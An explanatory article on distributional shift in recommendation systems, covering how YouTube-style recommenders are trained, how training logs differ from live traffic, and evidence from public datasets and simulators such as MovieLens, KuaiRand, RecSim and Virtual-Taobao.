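# Distributional shift in recommendation algorithms moved from narrow training environments to large video platforms

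## How a video recommender is trained and what distributional shift means

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is a program that chooses which items a service shows each user. On a video platform, it chooses the videos on the homepage, in the list beside the video now playing and in the feed of short clips. Modern recommenders learn to choose from records of which videos people saw, which ones they clicked and how long they stayed. Those records never quite match the conditions in which the recommender is used. This mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called distributional shift.

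The mismatch can be large when a recommender moves from a narrow setting to a broad one. Engineers may develop it on artificial users, or on a public dataset of a few thousand videos, and then want to run it for a billion people. Much of the published evidence comes from YouTube, whose engineers have described their recommenders in a series of papers from 2016 to 2026.

### One visit to YouTube

Suppose a viewer who has been watching videos about bicycle repair opens the YouTube homepage. The platform has a fraction of a second to fill the page and too many videos to examine each one closely, so it works in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described a two-stage design that later systems have largely kept. A *candidate generator* picks a few hundred videos from the whole catalogue, which held millions in 2016. A *ranker* then scores those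 more carefully and puts them in order.

The candidate generator is a neural network that turns the viewer's watch history, searches, region and device into a list of numbers, the vector u. Each video i has a vector v_i of the same length. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* gives the chance that the viewer watches video i next as

P(next watch = i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

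where the sum runs over every video in the catalogue. A bigger product v_i · u means a likelier watch. When a real viewer is waiting, only the order of the videos matters, so the system skips the sum and searches for the vectors that give the largest products.

The ranker scores only hundreds of videos, so it can use more information about each. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary of the system, the ranker used hundreds of features, and the most useful ones described the viewer's past interactions with the same video and similar ones. It predicted watch time because ranking by clicks alone tended to promote misleading videos that viewers abandoned.

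The videos at the top of the ranker's list form the *slate*, the set of items a user sees at one time. Say our cyclist sees three, clicks the second and watches it to the end. The platform's log then gains three rows, something like these:

| Video shown | Position | Clicked | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worn chain | 1 | no | 0 |
| Truing a wheel at home | 2 | yes | 6 |
| Highlights of a mountain race | 3 | no | 0 |

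Each row also stores what the system knew about the viewer at that moment. For the ranker, the visit yields one positive example, weighted in proportion to the six minutes, and two negative ones. For the candidate generator, it yields one example, in which the model must predict the next video watched using only what the viewer had done before then. Many older systems hid a random watch and predicted it from the rest of the history, including what came later, but the YouTube team found that this worked much less well.

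*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a cycle in which the platform trains a model on recent logs and deploys it, the model chooses new slates, and the responses to those slates become the next batch of training data.

*OneShot* (2026) still describes the usual industrial pipeline as retrieval, which narrows billions of items to a few thousand, followed by ranking, which narrows those to dozens. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, report that YouTube uses separate models for retrieval and ranking in production. There is now also a middle stage, called "prescoring". Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMinds*, describe a model of users' interests that feeds all three stages and trains continuously on the latest daily logs, at hundreds of millions of examples a day.

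### Policies, simulators and live experiments

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item for each user state, which is the information the system has about the viewer. One policy might show our cyclist the wheel video on six visits out of ten, while another might never show it. The *logging policy* is the earlier recommender, or mixture of recommenders, whose recommendations produced the training data.

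The logging policy matters because it determines which rows are missing from the log. If it left a pancake recipe off the slate, the log doesn't show whether the cyclist would have clicked on it. We would have to guess from data on other viewers and other videos whether a new policy should recommend the recipe.

Developers have two ways to find out how people respond to recommendations the logging policy didn't make. A *simulator* is a program that generates artificial user responses to recommendations. It is inexpensive to run and can't annoy real users, but its results are only as good as its *user model*, which predicts what users will do. A *live experiment*, also called an A/B test, is a randomised comparison of two recommenders on real users. The 2016 YouTube team used offline measurements to guide development but relied on live experiments for the final decision, because live results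 did not always match offline measurements.

### Three ways for the data to change

A video recommender takes an input x, which includes the viewer, video, time and device, and predicts a response y, such as a click or a completed watch. The *training distribution* p(x, y) is the mix of viewers, videos and outcomes in the training data. The *serving distribution* q(x, y) is the mix the model must score once it is running. Distributional shift means that p and q differ.

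Engineers partly construct the training distribution. In 2016 YouTube trained its candidate generator on all watches, including those on other websites, so that new videos could surface even if the recommender had never picked them. It also used the same number of examples from each user so that a small group of heavy viewers would not dominate. Both decisions moved p away from the raw record of what the recommender had shown.

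Any joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of response y given input x. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses these factorizations to distinguish three kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, more teenagers open the app on weekday mornings during school holidays. If each of them responds to a given video as a similar teenager would in term time, only the mix of viewers has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a less benign example, in which a media outlet's inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away.

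*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose viewers finish 10% of the videos on their slates on ordinary days and 20% on a public holiday, but the mix of lengths and subjects stays the same among both the finished videos and the unfinished ones. A model trained on ordinary days will then give scores that are too low on the holiday. By Bayes' rule, a video with a true 30% chance of being finished on an ordinary day has about a 49% chance on the holiday. Online shops have a similar problem during sales, when the share of clicks that end in a purchase jumps. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) builds on methods for label shift to deal with it.

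*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in P(y|x), which means the same input now leads to a different response. A football fan will probably click on a preview of a cup final the day before the match but ignore the same preview the day after it. A supervised model learns to estimate P(y|x), so concept shift makes its estimate out of date. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to.

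Whether a shift counts as a change in P(x) or in P(y|x) depends on what x contains. If the model's input includes the hours since the final whistle, the fan's loss of interest becomes a change in P(x), and a model with enough examples from after earlier finals could handle it. Real shifts usually mix the two. A holiday, for example, changes who is watching as well as how much they finish.

In 2016, YouTube's engineers described a candidate generator that was trained to predict the next watch anywhere on YouTube but used to fill the homepage. Someone who has just searched for "taylor swift" will most likely watch a video from the results page, so a model that has the search as input learns to reproduce that page. Those videos did very badly as homepage recommendations. This could be called concept shift in the terms above, because the same history leads to a different response when the viewer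 is on another page.

[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is a drafting error. Replace it with: "This comes closest to concept shift: the history is the same, and the response differs because the viewer is on another page."]

The engineers fixed this by discarding the order of the searches, so the model no longer had information about which search came just before the user watched the video.

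Launching a new recommender itself causes shift. According to *RGRecSys* (2022), a toolkit for testing recommenders, the training data come from the system already in production, so the distribution changes when a new model replaces that system.

### The importance weight

If only P(x) has changed, there is a simple correction. The *importance weight* of an example is the ratio of its probability in service to its probability in the training data:

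w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In an invented example of distributional shift, a platform's logs are 90% popular videos and 10% niche ones. A new candidate generator retrieves more niche videos, so the candidates that the ranker must score in service are 20% popular and 80% niche. The ranker wrongly predicts the viewer's response for 5% of popular videos and 30% of niche ones, so its overall error rate is 7.5% on the logged mix and 25% in service.

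| | Share of log, p | Share in service, q | Error rate | Weight, q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90% | 20% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Niche | 10% | 80% | 30% | 8 |

A test on the logs gives an error of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5%. In service, the error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 25%. The ranker is the same and viewers respond as they did before, but the videos with a 30% error rate now make up 80% of the total instead of 10%. If the ranker had the same error rate on both groups, its overall error would not have changed.

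Weighting each row of the log by q(x)/p(x) gives 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 8 × 0.30, which is 25% again, but from the old data alone. This works because p(x) × q(x)/p(x) is q(x). The same weights can be used in training, where a mistake on a niche video then counts 36 times as much as one on a popular video. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this kind of weighted training in 2000. A related reweighting, off-policy correction, trains a new policy on an old policy's log.

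Large weights make an estimate more sensitive to chance. In a log of 1,000 rows, only 100 are niche, and we'd expect 30 errors among them. If chance makes it 35, the unweighted error rises from 7.5% to 8%, while the weighted estimate rises from 25% to 29%. Where the log has no examples, p(x) is zero and there is nothing to weight.

The weights also don't help with concept shift. If tastes change and the error on niche videos rises to 50%, the true error in service is 41%, but the estimate from the reweighted old log is still 25%.

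### How narrow, and how large

Test environments can be far smaller than the platforms. Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ, their method for choosing slates with long-term engagement in mind, in a simulation with 10 candidate videos and slates of three. That makes 120 possible slates, few enough to list them all, which they needed to do to compare SlateQ with a simpler method. YouTube at the time had about a billion users and a hundred million videos, and its ranker received between hundreds and about a thousand candidates. A thousand candidates allow 166 million slates of three. *PLUM* (2025), by He, Heldt and colleagues, describes retrieving from a catalogue of billions of videos.

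Public datasets can be small too. The video benchmark KuaiRand-Pure has 7,583 items. *UNIQUE* (2026), which describes a recommender in Baidu's main app, uses KuaiRand-Pure mainly as a sanity check, not as evidence about large catalogues.

A method can fail at a larger scale without any distributional shift. Covington and Adams wrote that many algorithms that worked well on small problems failed to operate at YouTube's scale. Part of the difficulty was speed, because the system had tens of milliseconds to score millions of videos. An algorithm too slow to do this would fail even if p and q were identical.

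YouTube's published systems, including the 2016 recommender, the model in the 2019 live SlateQ experiment, and the models in *PLUM* and *TokenMinds*, learn from the platform's own logs. When SlateQ moved from the simulator to YouTube, the engineers trained a new model on YouTube data instead of releasing a policy trained only on simulated users.

A "narrow environment" may therefore be a simulator, a small dataset or a log of what an older system showed its users. Such a log can have hundreds of billions of rows and still be narrow. If the old ranker rarely showed wheel-truing videos to people who had never watched a cycling video, the log contains very little data on how those people would respond to them.

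## Measuring how the training data differ from the live platform

Engineers can measure how narrow a log is before they deploy a model trained on it. They first list what the model will score on the live platform and compare that with the training examples. Then they work out which differences affect the model's error, and whether they can correct each one by reweighting the log or need to collect new data.

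### What the ranker scores and what it learns from

A ranker learns from videos that people saw, but its job is to score candidates, and people never see most of those. Public datasets usually leave the unseen candidates out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RecFlow*, released logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou that include a sample of them. The logs cover 9.4 million requests by 42,000 users over 37 days in early 2024. Each request went through six stages:

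| Stage | Videos received | Videos passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | whole catalogue | 8,000 |
| Pre-ranking | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Coarse ranking | 3,000 | 500 |
| Ranking | 500 | 120 |
| Re-ranking | 120 | 10 |
| Edge ranking | 10 | 6 |

The ranker scores 500 videos per request, and the user gives feedback on at most 6 of them. Some people close the app before they reach the sixth, so the average in the released data is about four per request. Of the 82 million videos in the dataset, 89% were never shown to any of these users.

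*Exposure bias* is the distortion caused by having feedback only on items that an earlier system showed, as with the pancake recipe that our cyclist never saw. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) separates this from *selection bias*, which arises when users choose which items to rate. Exposure bias is one reason offline tests can mislead. For example, *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranker at Spotify that only matched the old one offline but beat it in a live experiment.

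The gap is bigger for the coarse-ranking stage than for the ranker. The coarse-ranking stage learns from the same six videos but has to score 3,000, so it gets feedback on at most one candidate in 500, compared with one in 83 for the ranker. The ranker's candidates have also passed through one more filter, so they should look more like the videos that people see. *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (2022) gives direct evidence of the problem at an early stage. The pre-ranking model and the ranker gave similar score distributions to the videos users saw, but quite different ones to the full set of pre-ranking candidates.

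### Adding unshown candidates to the training data

Li and colleagues tried a simple fix in which they took candidates that earlier or later stages had dropped and added them to the training data as negative examples, as if the user had seen them and not been interested. They then tested the models on the last day's requests with two measures of ranking quality.

*Recall@K* is the share of relevant videos that the model ranks in its top K. A video is relevant here if the user watched it for long enough to count. *NDCG@K*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on where the relevant videos rank within the top K. Each one at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total possible. Suppose the cyclist watched two of the candidates, and the model ranks one 2nd and the other 150th. Recall@100 is then 1/2. The video in 2nd place adds 0.63, and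 a perfect ordering would total 1 + 0.63, so NDCG@100 is 0.63/1.63, or about 0.39.

For coarse ranking, Recall@100 was 27% when the model trained only on shown videos. The test had roughly 500 candidates per request, so a random ordering would have scored about 20%. Adding ten unshown videos from each group to the training data raised Recall@100 to about 46%. For the ranker, the same change raised NDCG@50 from 0.045 to 0.078.

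A third measure, *AUC*, got worse. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Li and colleagues computed it on shown videos only, and the ranker's score fell from 0.727 to 0.602. They say this happened because the extra negatives trained the model to recognise plainly unsuitable candidates but made it worse at telling apart the few good ones that reach the screen. Recall and NDCG are closer to the ranker's task because they cover the candidates it has to score, but the drop in AUC matters if the model also has to order the last few videos.

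The higher Recall should also be read with caution, because only videos that the old system showed can count as relevant in this test. A model that learns to reject whatever the old system rejected will do well, even if users would have enjoyed some of those videos. The results suggest that some of the added negatives were mislabeled. Unshown videos that the ranker had placed near the top barely helped coarse ranking, raising Recall@100 only to 29%. In the retrieval stage, adding ten negatives from the re-ranker's top picks cut Recall@100 from 0.46% to 0.22%. Li and colleagues think such videos include some that the user would have liked. They also report that some of the algorithms they explored have since gone into service and brought consistent gains.

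*On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* instead uses the ranker's scores as substitute labels for unshown candidates. This avoids treating every unshown video as a failure, but the pre-ranking model then inherits any mistakes the ranker makes on videos with little feedback.

### Comparing logged and live examples

If videos fall into only two groups, we can compare the log with the live candidates by counting the videos in each group. But a real ranker has hundreds of features, and the differences may lie in combinations of them, such as long videos shown to new users at night. A *domain classifier* can find such differences. Engineers mix logged examples with candidates from live requests, label each one by its source, and train a model to predict the label. They don't need to know how users responded, so candidates that were never shown are as useful here as those that were.

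If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no difference in the features it can see. If it does better, its output also gives the importance weights. Let c(x) be its estimate of the probability that an example with features x is live, and let it train on n_log logged examples and n_live live ones. We'd expect about n_live × q(x) live examples with those features and n_log × p(x) logged ones, so the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimate the ratio of the two. Rearranging gives

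w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = (n_log / n_live) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

In the earlier example of popular and niche videos, a sample of 1,000 logged and 1,000 live examples would contain 100 logged niche videos and 800 live ones. A good classifier would therefore give a niche video an 8/9 chance of being live. That is odds of 8 to 1, which matches the weight of 8 we calculated before.

When c(x) is close to 1, small errors in it can change the weight a lot. If the classifier output 0.95 instead of 0.89, the weight would be 19 instead of about 8. A classifier can also detect differences that don't matter. For example, a new version of the app might make every live example easy to recognise without changing what anyone watches. Weighting by app version would then add noise without any benefit, so it's better to leave such features out.

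### Finding the differences that matter

To find out which differences matter, engineers compute the model's error separately for each *slice* of the data, such as niche videos, new users or one country. If the error within each slice g stays the same, the change in overall error is

Σ_g (q_g − p_g) × error_g

where p_g and q_g are the slice's shares of the log and of the live candidates. In the popular and niche example, showing the ranker fewer popular videos takes 3.5 percentage points off the error and showing it more niche ones adds 21, which accounts for the whole rise from 7.5% to 25%. An engineer with a long list of slices can sort them by this product and start at the top.

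*RGRecSys* automates slicing and a related test in which the user changes the mix of the test data. In a demonstration on 100,000 film ratings, men supplied 74% of the training data and women 26%, and the models did worse for women. Every model performed worse when the test set was rebalanced to half men and half women. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this single small trial.

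An average can hide a decline in part of the data. Bansal, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems*, studied a model that recommends Amazon products by comparing their titles. They fine-tuned a general language model on pairs of related products, leaving out five product categories. Fine-tuning raised the share of searches where the top recommendation was relevant from 20% to 39% in the categories used for training, but lowered it from 31% to 28% in the five unseen categories.

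One cause was that the model had learned shortcuts. Rowenta products often go together, so it gave a lot of weight to the fragment "rowe". When Bansal and colleagues gave it a spoke wrench made by Rowe, it matched the wrench to a Rowenta cleaning kit. They also distinguish a change in what people search for from a change in which items are available to recommend. The equivalent on a video platform would be to break down results by viewer and by video separately, since a model may perform well for new viewers but poorly on new videos.

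Slicing requires recorded outcomes, so it can measure the error only on niche videos that people saw.

### When reweighting is enough

Once engineers know which slices matter, they can ask whether the log has enough examples to reweight. The *effective sample size* gives a rough answer:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

When all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of examples, and it shrinks as the weights become more unequal. In a log of 1,000 examples, 900 popular videos each have a weight of 0.22 and 100 niche ones each have a weight of 8. The weights add up to about 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so n_eff = 1,000,000/6,444, or about 155. A weighted estimate from this log is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 155 live examples. A bigger log would help here, because a million rows with the same mix would have an n_eff of about 155,000.

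Even exactly correct weights can give inaccurate estimates if they are too uneven. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, simulated a platform where the exact probability of every recommendation was known. When some kinds of video were rarely shown to some users, the effective sample size fell to 5.3% of the rows. The correctly weighted averages had an error of 0.052 in comparisons between video categories, while a cruder method that subtracted each user's average had an error of 0.021. In a further test, giving each user five times as many recommendations roughly halved the weighted error.

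More rows don't help when the log has no examples of a type of video. Suppose 10% of the live candidates are recorded livestreams, which the old system never showed. The log has no livestream rows to weight, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated only from rows in the log. Averaging the weights over the log can expose the gap. If the weights are accurate, their average is 1 when the log covers every type of video among the live candidates. Here it would be 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the livestreams' share.

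A model may still make reasonable predictions about livestreams from their titles or from similar videos, but the log can't be used to check them. To do that, the platform has to show some livestreams and record how people respond. It also needs new responses after a concept shift, which the domain classifier would miss because it compares only features. Reweighting suits the remaining cases, where the log has a fair number of examples from every important slice and people still respond as they did before.

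### MovieLens as a training environment

Researchers without access to a platform usually work with public data, and can ask the same questions about it. The best-known dataset is MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from a recommendation website run by the GroupLens research group. MovieLens-32M, one version of it, has 32 million ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users. That is a large dataset, but it is small compared with a video platform's logs.

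*Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the unusual way the MovieLens site collects ratings. A new user first divides points among groups of films, then must rate 15 films from a limited pool of mostly well-known titles before getting full access. After that, the user picks one of four recommendation algorithms and rates films from the lists it produces. Among nearly 25,000 users who joined between 2015 and 2018 and gave at least 35 ratings, 49% entered all their ratings in one day.

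Nobody watches dozens of films in a day, so users who rated that many were mostly recalling films they had seen before, which is a different task from deciding whether to spend the next ten minutes on a video. The order of the ratings also partly reflects the order in which the site displayed the films. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model trained on MovieLens learns how people interact with MovieLens, which may not carry over to other services. MovieLens also has no record of films that users saw listed but passed over, so it lacks the negative examples that a video ranker gets from its log.

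*Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (Smucker and Chamani, 2025) provides some evidence on whether MovieLens at least identifies the better methods. In the study, 51 MovieLens users looked at the poster, plot summary and cast of films recommended by a range of algorithms and said how much they wanted to watch each one. An ordinary test hides some existing ratings and measures how well an algorithm predicts them. On that test, recommending the most popular films ranked in the middle of 22 sets of recommendations, but it was among the worst when ranked by the participants' own judgments. The participants were unusually keen, with an average of 1,425 ratings each, and may care less for popular films than most people do.

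Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used those judgements to check the rankings of 45 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The best agreement between an ordinary MovieLens test and the users' judgements was 0.43, which means that both put about 70% of the pairs of models in the same order. For lists of ten films, the best agreement was 0.29. The model that ranked first on the users' judgements never ranked higher than 23rd in an ordinary test.

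These comparisons are between two tests on the same website. Neither study checks whether the methods that do best on MovieLens also do best on an industrial log, so they don't show how well MovieLens results hold on a video platform. But if the ordinary test is this weak a guide to what MovieLens users want, it is probably a poor guide to what YouTube viewers want too.

### What KuaiRec and KuaiRand add

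Two datasets from Kuaishou come closer to a video platform. For one of them, *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to fill the gaps in the log. They chose 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with a lot of viewing in common, then spent 15 days inserting the videos each user had not yet seen into that user's feed. The resulting table has 4.7 million responses and is 99.6% complete. The rest are missing because some users had blocked certain creators. A second table, which covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos and is 16.3% complete, serves as training data.

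When a dataset records almost every response, researchers can hide some and see how much an evaluation changes. Gao and colleagues did this with eight recommenders, four of which could also ask users what kinds of video they wanted. When they kept mainly popular or well-liked videos, the recommenders' ranking changed. In a version where each user liked several videos, the ranking changed even when they removed responses at random. Filling the gaps with predicted responses only partly fixed this.

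KuaiRec is narrow in its own way, because people who had already watched many of the same videos are probably not typical. Gao and colleagues compared the selected users with all Kuaishou users on six features, including age and location, and found no statistically significant difference. This is stronger evidence that the two groups have similar backgrounds than that they watch similar videos. Parajuli and colleagues also ran their comparison on KuaiRec, and the ordinary test tended to reverse the ranking from the complete table, with tau between −0.17 and −0.59. They suggest several possible reasons, including that some of their models treated watch times as ratings and that they could not split the data by date. The reversal may therefore be due more to their set-up than to how video platforms work in general.

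*KuaiRand* covers far more users, but not every pairing of user and video. For 17 days in 2022, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) occasionally replaced one video in a recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset has 1.2 million of these insertions for 27,285 users, along with their ordinary recommendations. Among earlier datasets of random recommendations, one from Yahoo had 54,000 ratings, and another had millions of clicks but only 80 items. Because the inserted videos in *KuaiRand* were chosen at random, the responses to them are free of exposure bias within that pool. With only about 43 insertions per user, these data are better suited to testing a recommender than to training one from scratch.

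KuaiRand contains both an ordinary recommendation log and a log of videos inserted at random, so it can be used to measure how the two differ. Zhang and colleagues took the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both logs and met their other conditions. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was inserted at random. Both groups contained the same videos, so a different catalogue can't explain the gap. The recommender presumably showed each video to people who were likely to enjoy it, though position in the feed and time of day may also have differed. The ranking of categories changed much less than the average share watched, and seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both logs.

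Weighting also can't correct for videos that are missing from the data. In this comparison, about a quarter of the random insertions for these users were videos that never appeared in their ordinary recommendations in the matched data. The pool itself is also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the full KuaiRand log.

A modest amount of random data can correct the ordinary log for a while. Zhang and colleagues used the first nine days of random insertions to estimate how much the log overstated viewing in each category, then applied those corrections to the following eight days. The average error in the category means fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they used a single correction for all categories. The test covered only people who came back in the second period and appeared in both logs, about 83% of the users in the first period.

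## Training in a simulator and moving to real users

KuaiRand has only about 43 random insertions per user, and each one took up a place in somebody's feed. A simulator has no such limit. It can also run whole sessions, so a recommender can try a plan and measure how long simulated users stay. But a policy that does well with simulated users may do worse with real ones, and this drop in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

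### A simulated viewer

A simulator needs a model of the items, a state for each user, a rule for how users choose from a slate, and rules for how their interests and patience change afterwards. Ie and colleagues built a small one to test SlateQ, and Google later released a more general version called RecSim.

In the simulator, every video belongs to one of 20 topics and has a quality score. Average quality is below zero in 14 topics and above zero in the other six, so most of what the recommender could show is poor. At each step, the simulator draws 10 candidates, and the recommender picks three of them for the slate.

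The user state consists of an interest in each topic, from −1 to 1, and a time budget of 200 units. The recommender has access to each video's quality and the user's interests, but not the budget. Users see a video's topic before they choose it, but learn its quality only by watching.

The choice model gives the probability that a user picks video i from the slate:

P(i | slate) = v_i / (v_0 + Σ_j v_j)

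Here v_i is a score that rises with the user's interest in the video's topic, and v_0 is the score for choosing nothing. Suppose the cyclist's slate has a repair video with a score of 3 and two other videos with scores of 1, and v_0 is also 1. The cyclist has a 3/6, or 50%, chance of choosing the repair video. If a second repair video with a score of 3 replaces one of the other videos, the chance of choosing the first repair video falls to 3/8, because the two now compete for the same click.

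Watching a video uses 4 units of the budget, less a bonus for quality. In the experiments, the bonus is about 1.06 times the quality score, so a video of quality 2 uses about 1.9 units and one of quality −2 uses about 6.1. If the user picks nothing from a slate, 0.5 units are used. The session ends when the budget runs out, so higher-quality videos make sessions longer.

After each video, the user's interest I in its topic also changes by 0.3 × |I| × (1 − |I|), rising with probability (1 + I)/2 and otherwise falling. For example, an interest of 0.5 changes by 0.075 and has a 75% chance of rising.

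These rules set up a conflict between getting clicks now and extending the session. If the cyclist's favourite topic is a poor one, a slate full of it will get clicks but use up the budget quickly. A policy that plans ahead can accept fewer clicks at first and steer the cyclist towards better topics.

### What planning ahead gained

A short-term policy ranks videos by their predicted immediate engagement. SlateQ uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most total reward. For each video i, SlateQ estimates Q_i, the expected engagement from now until the end of the session if the user picks that video.

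Slates make this hard because there are so many of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three different topics from 20, and a method that learned a separate value for each combination beat random recommendations by only 2.2%, against 6.3% for one version of SlateQ. SlateQ gets the value of a slate from the values of its videos:

Q(slate) = Σ_i P(i | slate) × Q_i

The sum includes the option of choosing nothing. The formula holds if the user picks at most one video and the videos they pass over don't affect what they do later.

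Ie and colleagues give an example of how the choice model matters, in which a user picks each option with probability proportional to its score. Choosing nothing has a score of 1 and a value of 0. Video A has a score of 2 and a value of 0.8, while B and C each have a score of 1 and a value of 1. A slate of A and B is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65, and a slate of B and C is worth 2/3, or about 0.67. The best slate of two leaves out A, even though A is the best video to show on its own, because A takes clicks away from videos that are worth more.

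They trained two kinds of long-term policy. *SARSA* estimates the value of the policy already in use and then improves on it by one step. *Q-learning* tries to estimate the value of the best possible policy, so it has to work out the best next slate many times during training. These are the results for 5,000 simulated users:

| Policy | Average return | Gain over random | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
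| Random | 159.2 | – | −0.59 |
| Short-term | 166.3 | 4.46% | −0.54 |
| Long-term, simple SARSA | 168.4 | 5.78% | −0.49 |
| Long-term, best Q-learning | 174.6 | 9.67% | −0.31 |

The return is the total engagement in a session. The best long-term policy gained about twice as much over random choice as the short-term one did, by showing better videos. Gaps of one or two points in the table could be due to chance, because in another test with the same settings, random choice scored 160.6 and simple SARSA 170.7.

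### What moved from the simulator to YouTube

For the live experiment, Ie and colleagues chose simple SARSA, which sorts videos by v_i × Q_i and shows the top ones. They started from YouTube's production ranker, kept its inputs and network structure, and trained it to predict long-term engagement as well as its usual outputs. The training data were pairs of consecutive homepage visits from YouTube's logs. For each video that a viewer clicked, the training target was

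engagement with this video + Σ_i P(i | next slate) × Q_i

so the model learned to give credit to a video that tended to precede a good next visit.

The experiment ran for three weeks on a small share of users. It compared long-term recommendations with those of the production system, which ranked videos by immediate engagement and had already been heavily tuned by engineers. Users who got the long-term recommendations spent more time in their sessions, and the increase was consistent and statistically significant.

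Only the slate formula and the training procedure carried over from the simulator. The experiment is good evidence that the method works outside the simulator, but it can't measure a sim-to-real gap because no policy trained in the simulator was tested on real users. The 5.78% gain in the simulator was also not a forecast of the gain on YouTube.

Google researchers Mladenov and Hsu (2019) wrote in *RecSim* that high-fidelity simulation of all user behaviour was not an explicit goal, and they listed fitting the user models to real logs as future work. A successor, RecSim NG, could learn its models from data and include user states that the recommender can't see. But Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* that they had mostly used it to study particular phenomena under controlled conditions. In their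 demonstration, creators post less when few people watch them. A recommender that ignores this loses its niche creators, and those creators' viewers end up with mainstream videos that they like less. An engineer can learn from this result even if the simulated viewers don't closely match real ones.

Another YouTube team, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), wrote in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* that the complex dynamics of recommendation made it "non-viable" to simulate realistic data, so their system learned mostly from logs. This position is compatible with that of the SlateQ paper, which Paul Covington also co-wrote. A crude simulator can show whether an algorithm handles slates, but its simulated viewers may be too unrealistic to teach a recommender what people want.

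### A policy trained on simulated shoppers

Alibaba's shopping site, Taobao, used a policy trained in a simulator to serve real people. For *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to train the site's search engine by reinforcement learning, but this would have needed far too many trials on real customers. They instead built a simulator from about 400 million records, which they collected by running an engine that ranked products at random on part of the live site.

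The simulator has to generate both customers and their behaviour. Shi and colleagues trained one network to generate customers with search requests and another to tell them from real ones, so that each improved by competing with the other. The usual form of this method kept producing the most common kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues added rewards for variety and for matching the mix of real customers.

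The simulated customer learned its behaviour through a similar contest. It looked at a page of results and then bought something, turned the page or left, and it earned a reward when its records passed for real ones. A model of the search engine learned alongside it so that the customer model would respond sensibly to different engines, since the purpose was to train a new one.

On the real site, the policy trained in this simulator led to a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that learned directly from the same records by supervised learning. The simulator-trained policy also brought in over 2% more revenue than supervised learning.

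This is much more direct evidence of transfer than the SlateQ experiment, but the baselines were weak. Both were policies trained to copy the ranking choices that had preceded purchases in randomly ranked data, and Shi and colleagues did not report a comparison with Taobao's ordinary production engine. The task also differed from choosing videos from a catalogue because, as *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, a policy in Virtual-Taobao outputs 27 numbers and never selects a specific item.

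To see how long such a policy might last, Shi and colleagues also trained one in a simulator built from a single day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. When they used a simpler way of imitating customers, the resulting policy was worse than random after a month. These tests used only simulated customers, so they suggest that the user model goes out of date but don't show how quickly sales on the real site would have fallen.

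### Where simulated users go wrong

The choice model that a policy assumes may be wrong. Ie and colleagues tested this by changing how their simulated users chose videos while the policies still assumed the old rule. Under the new rule, users read down the slate and take the first video that appeals to them, and their attention falls by 35% with each position. The best long-term policy still did better than the short-term one, but its gain over a random policy fell from 9.67% to 4.82%, and the short-term policy's gain fell from 4.46% to 2.31%.

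The wrong assumption may not explain the whole drop. When users pay little attention to the lower positions, any recommender can gain less from the items it places there, so even a policy trained for the new rule might have gained less than 9.67%. Ie and colleagues did not train such a policy, so we can't separate the two effects.

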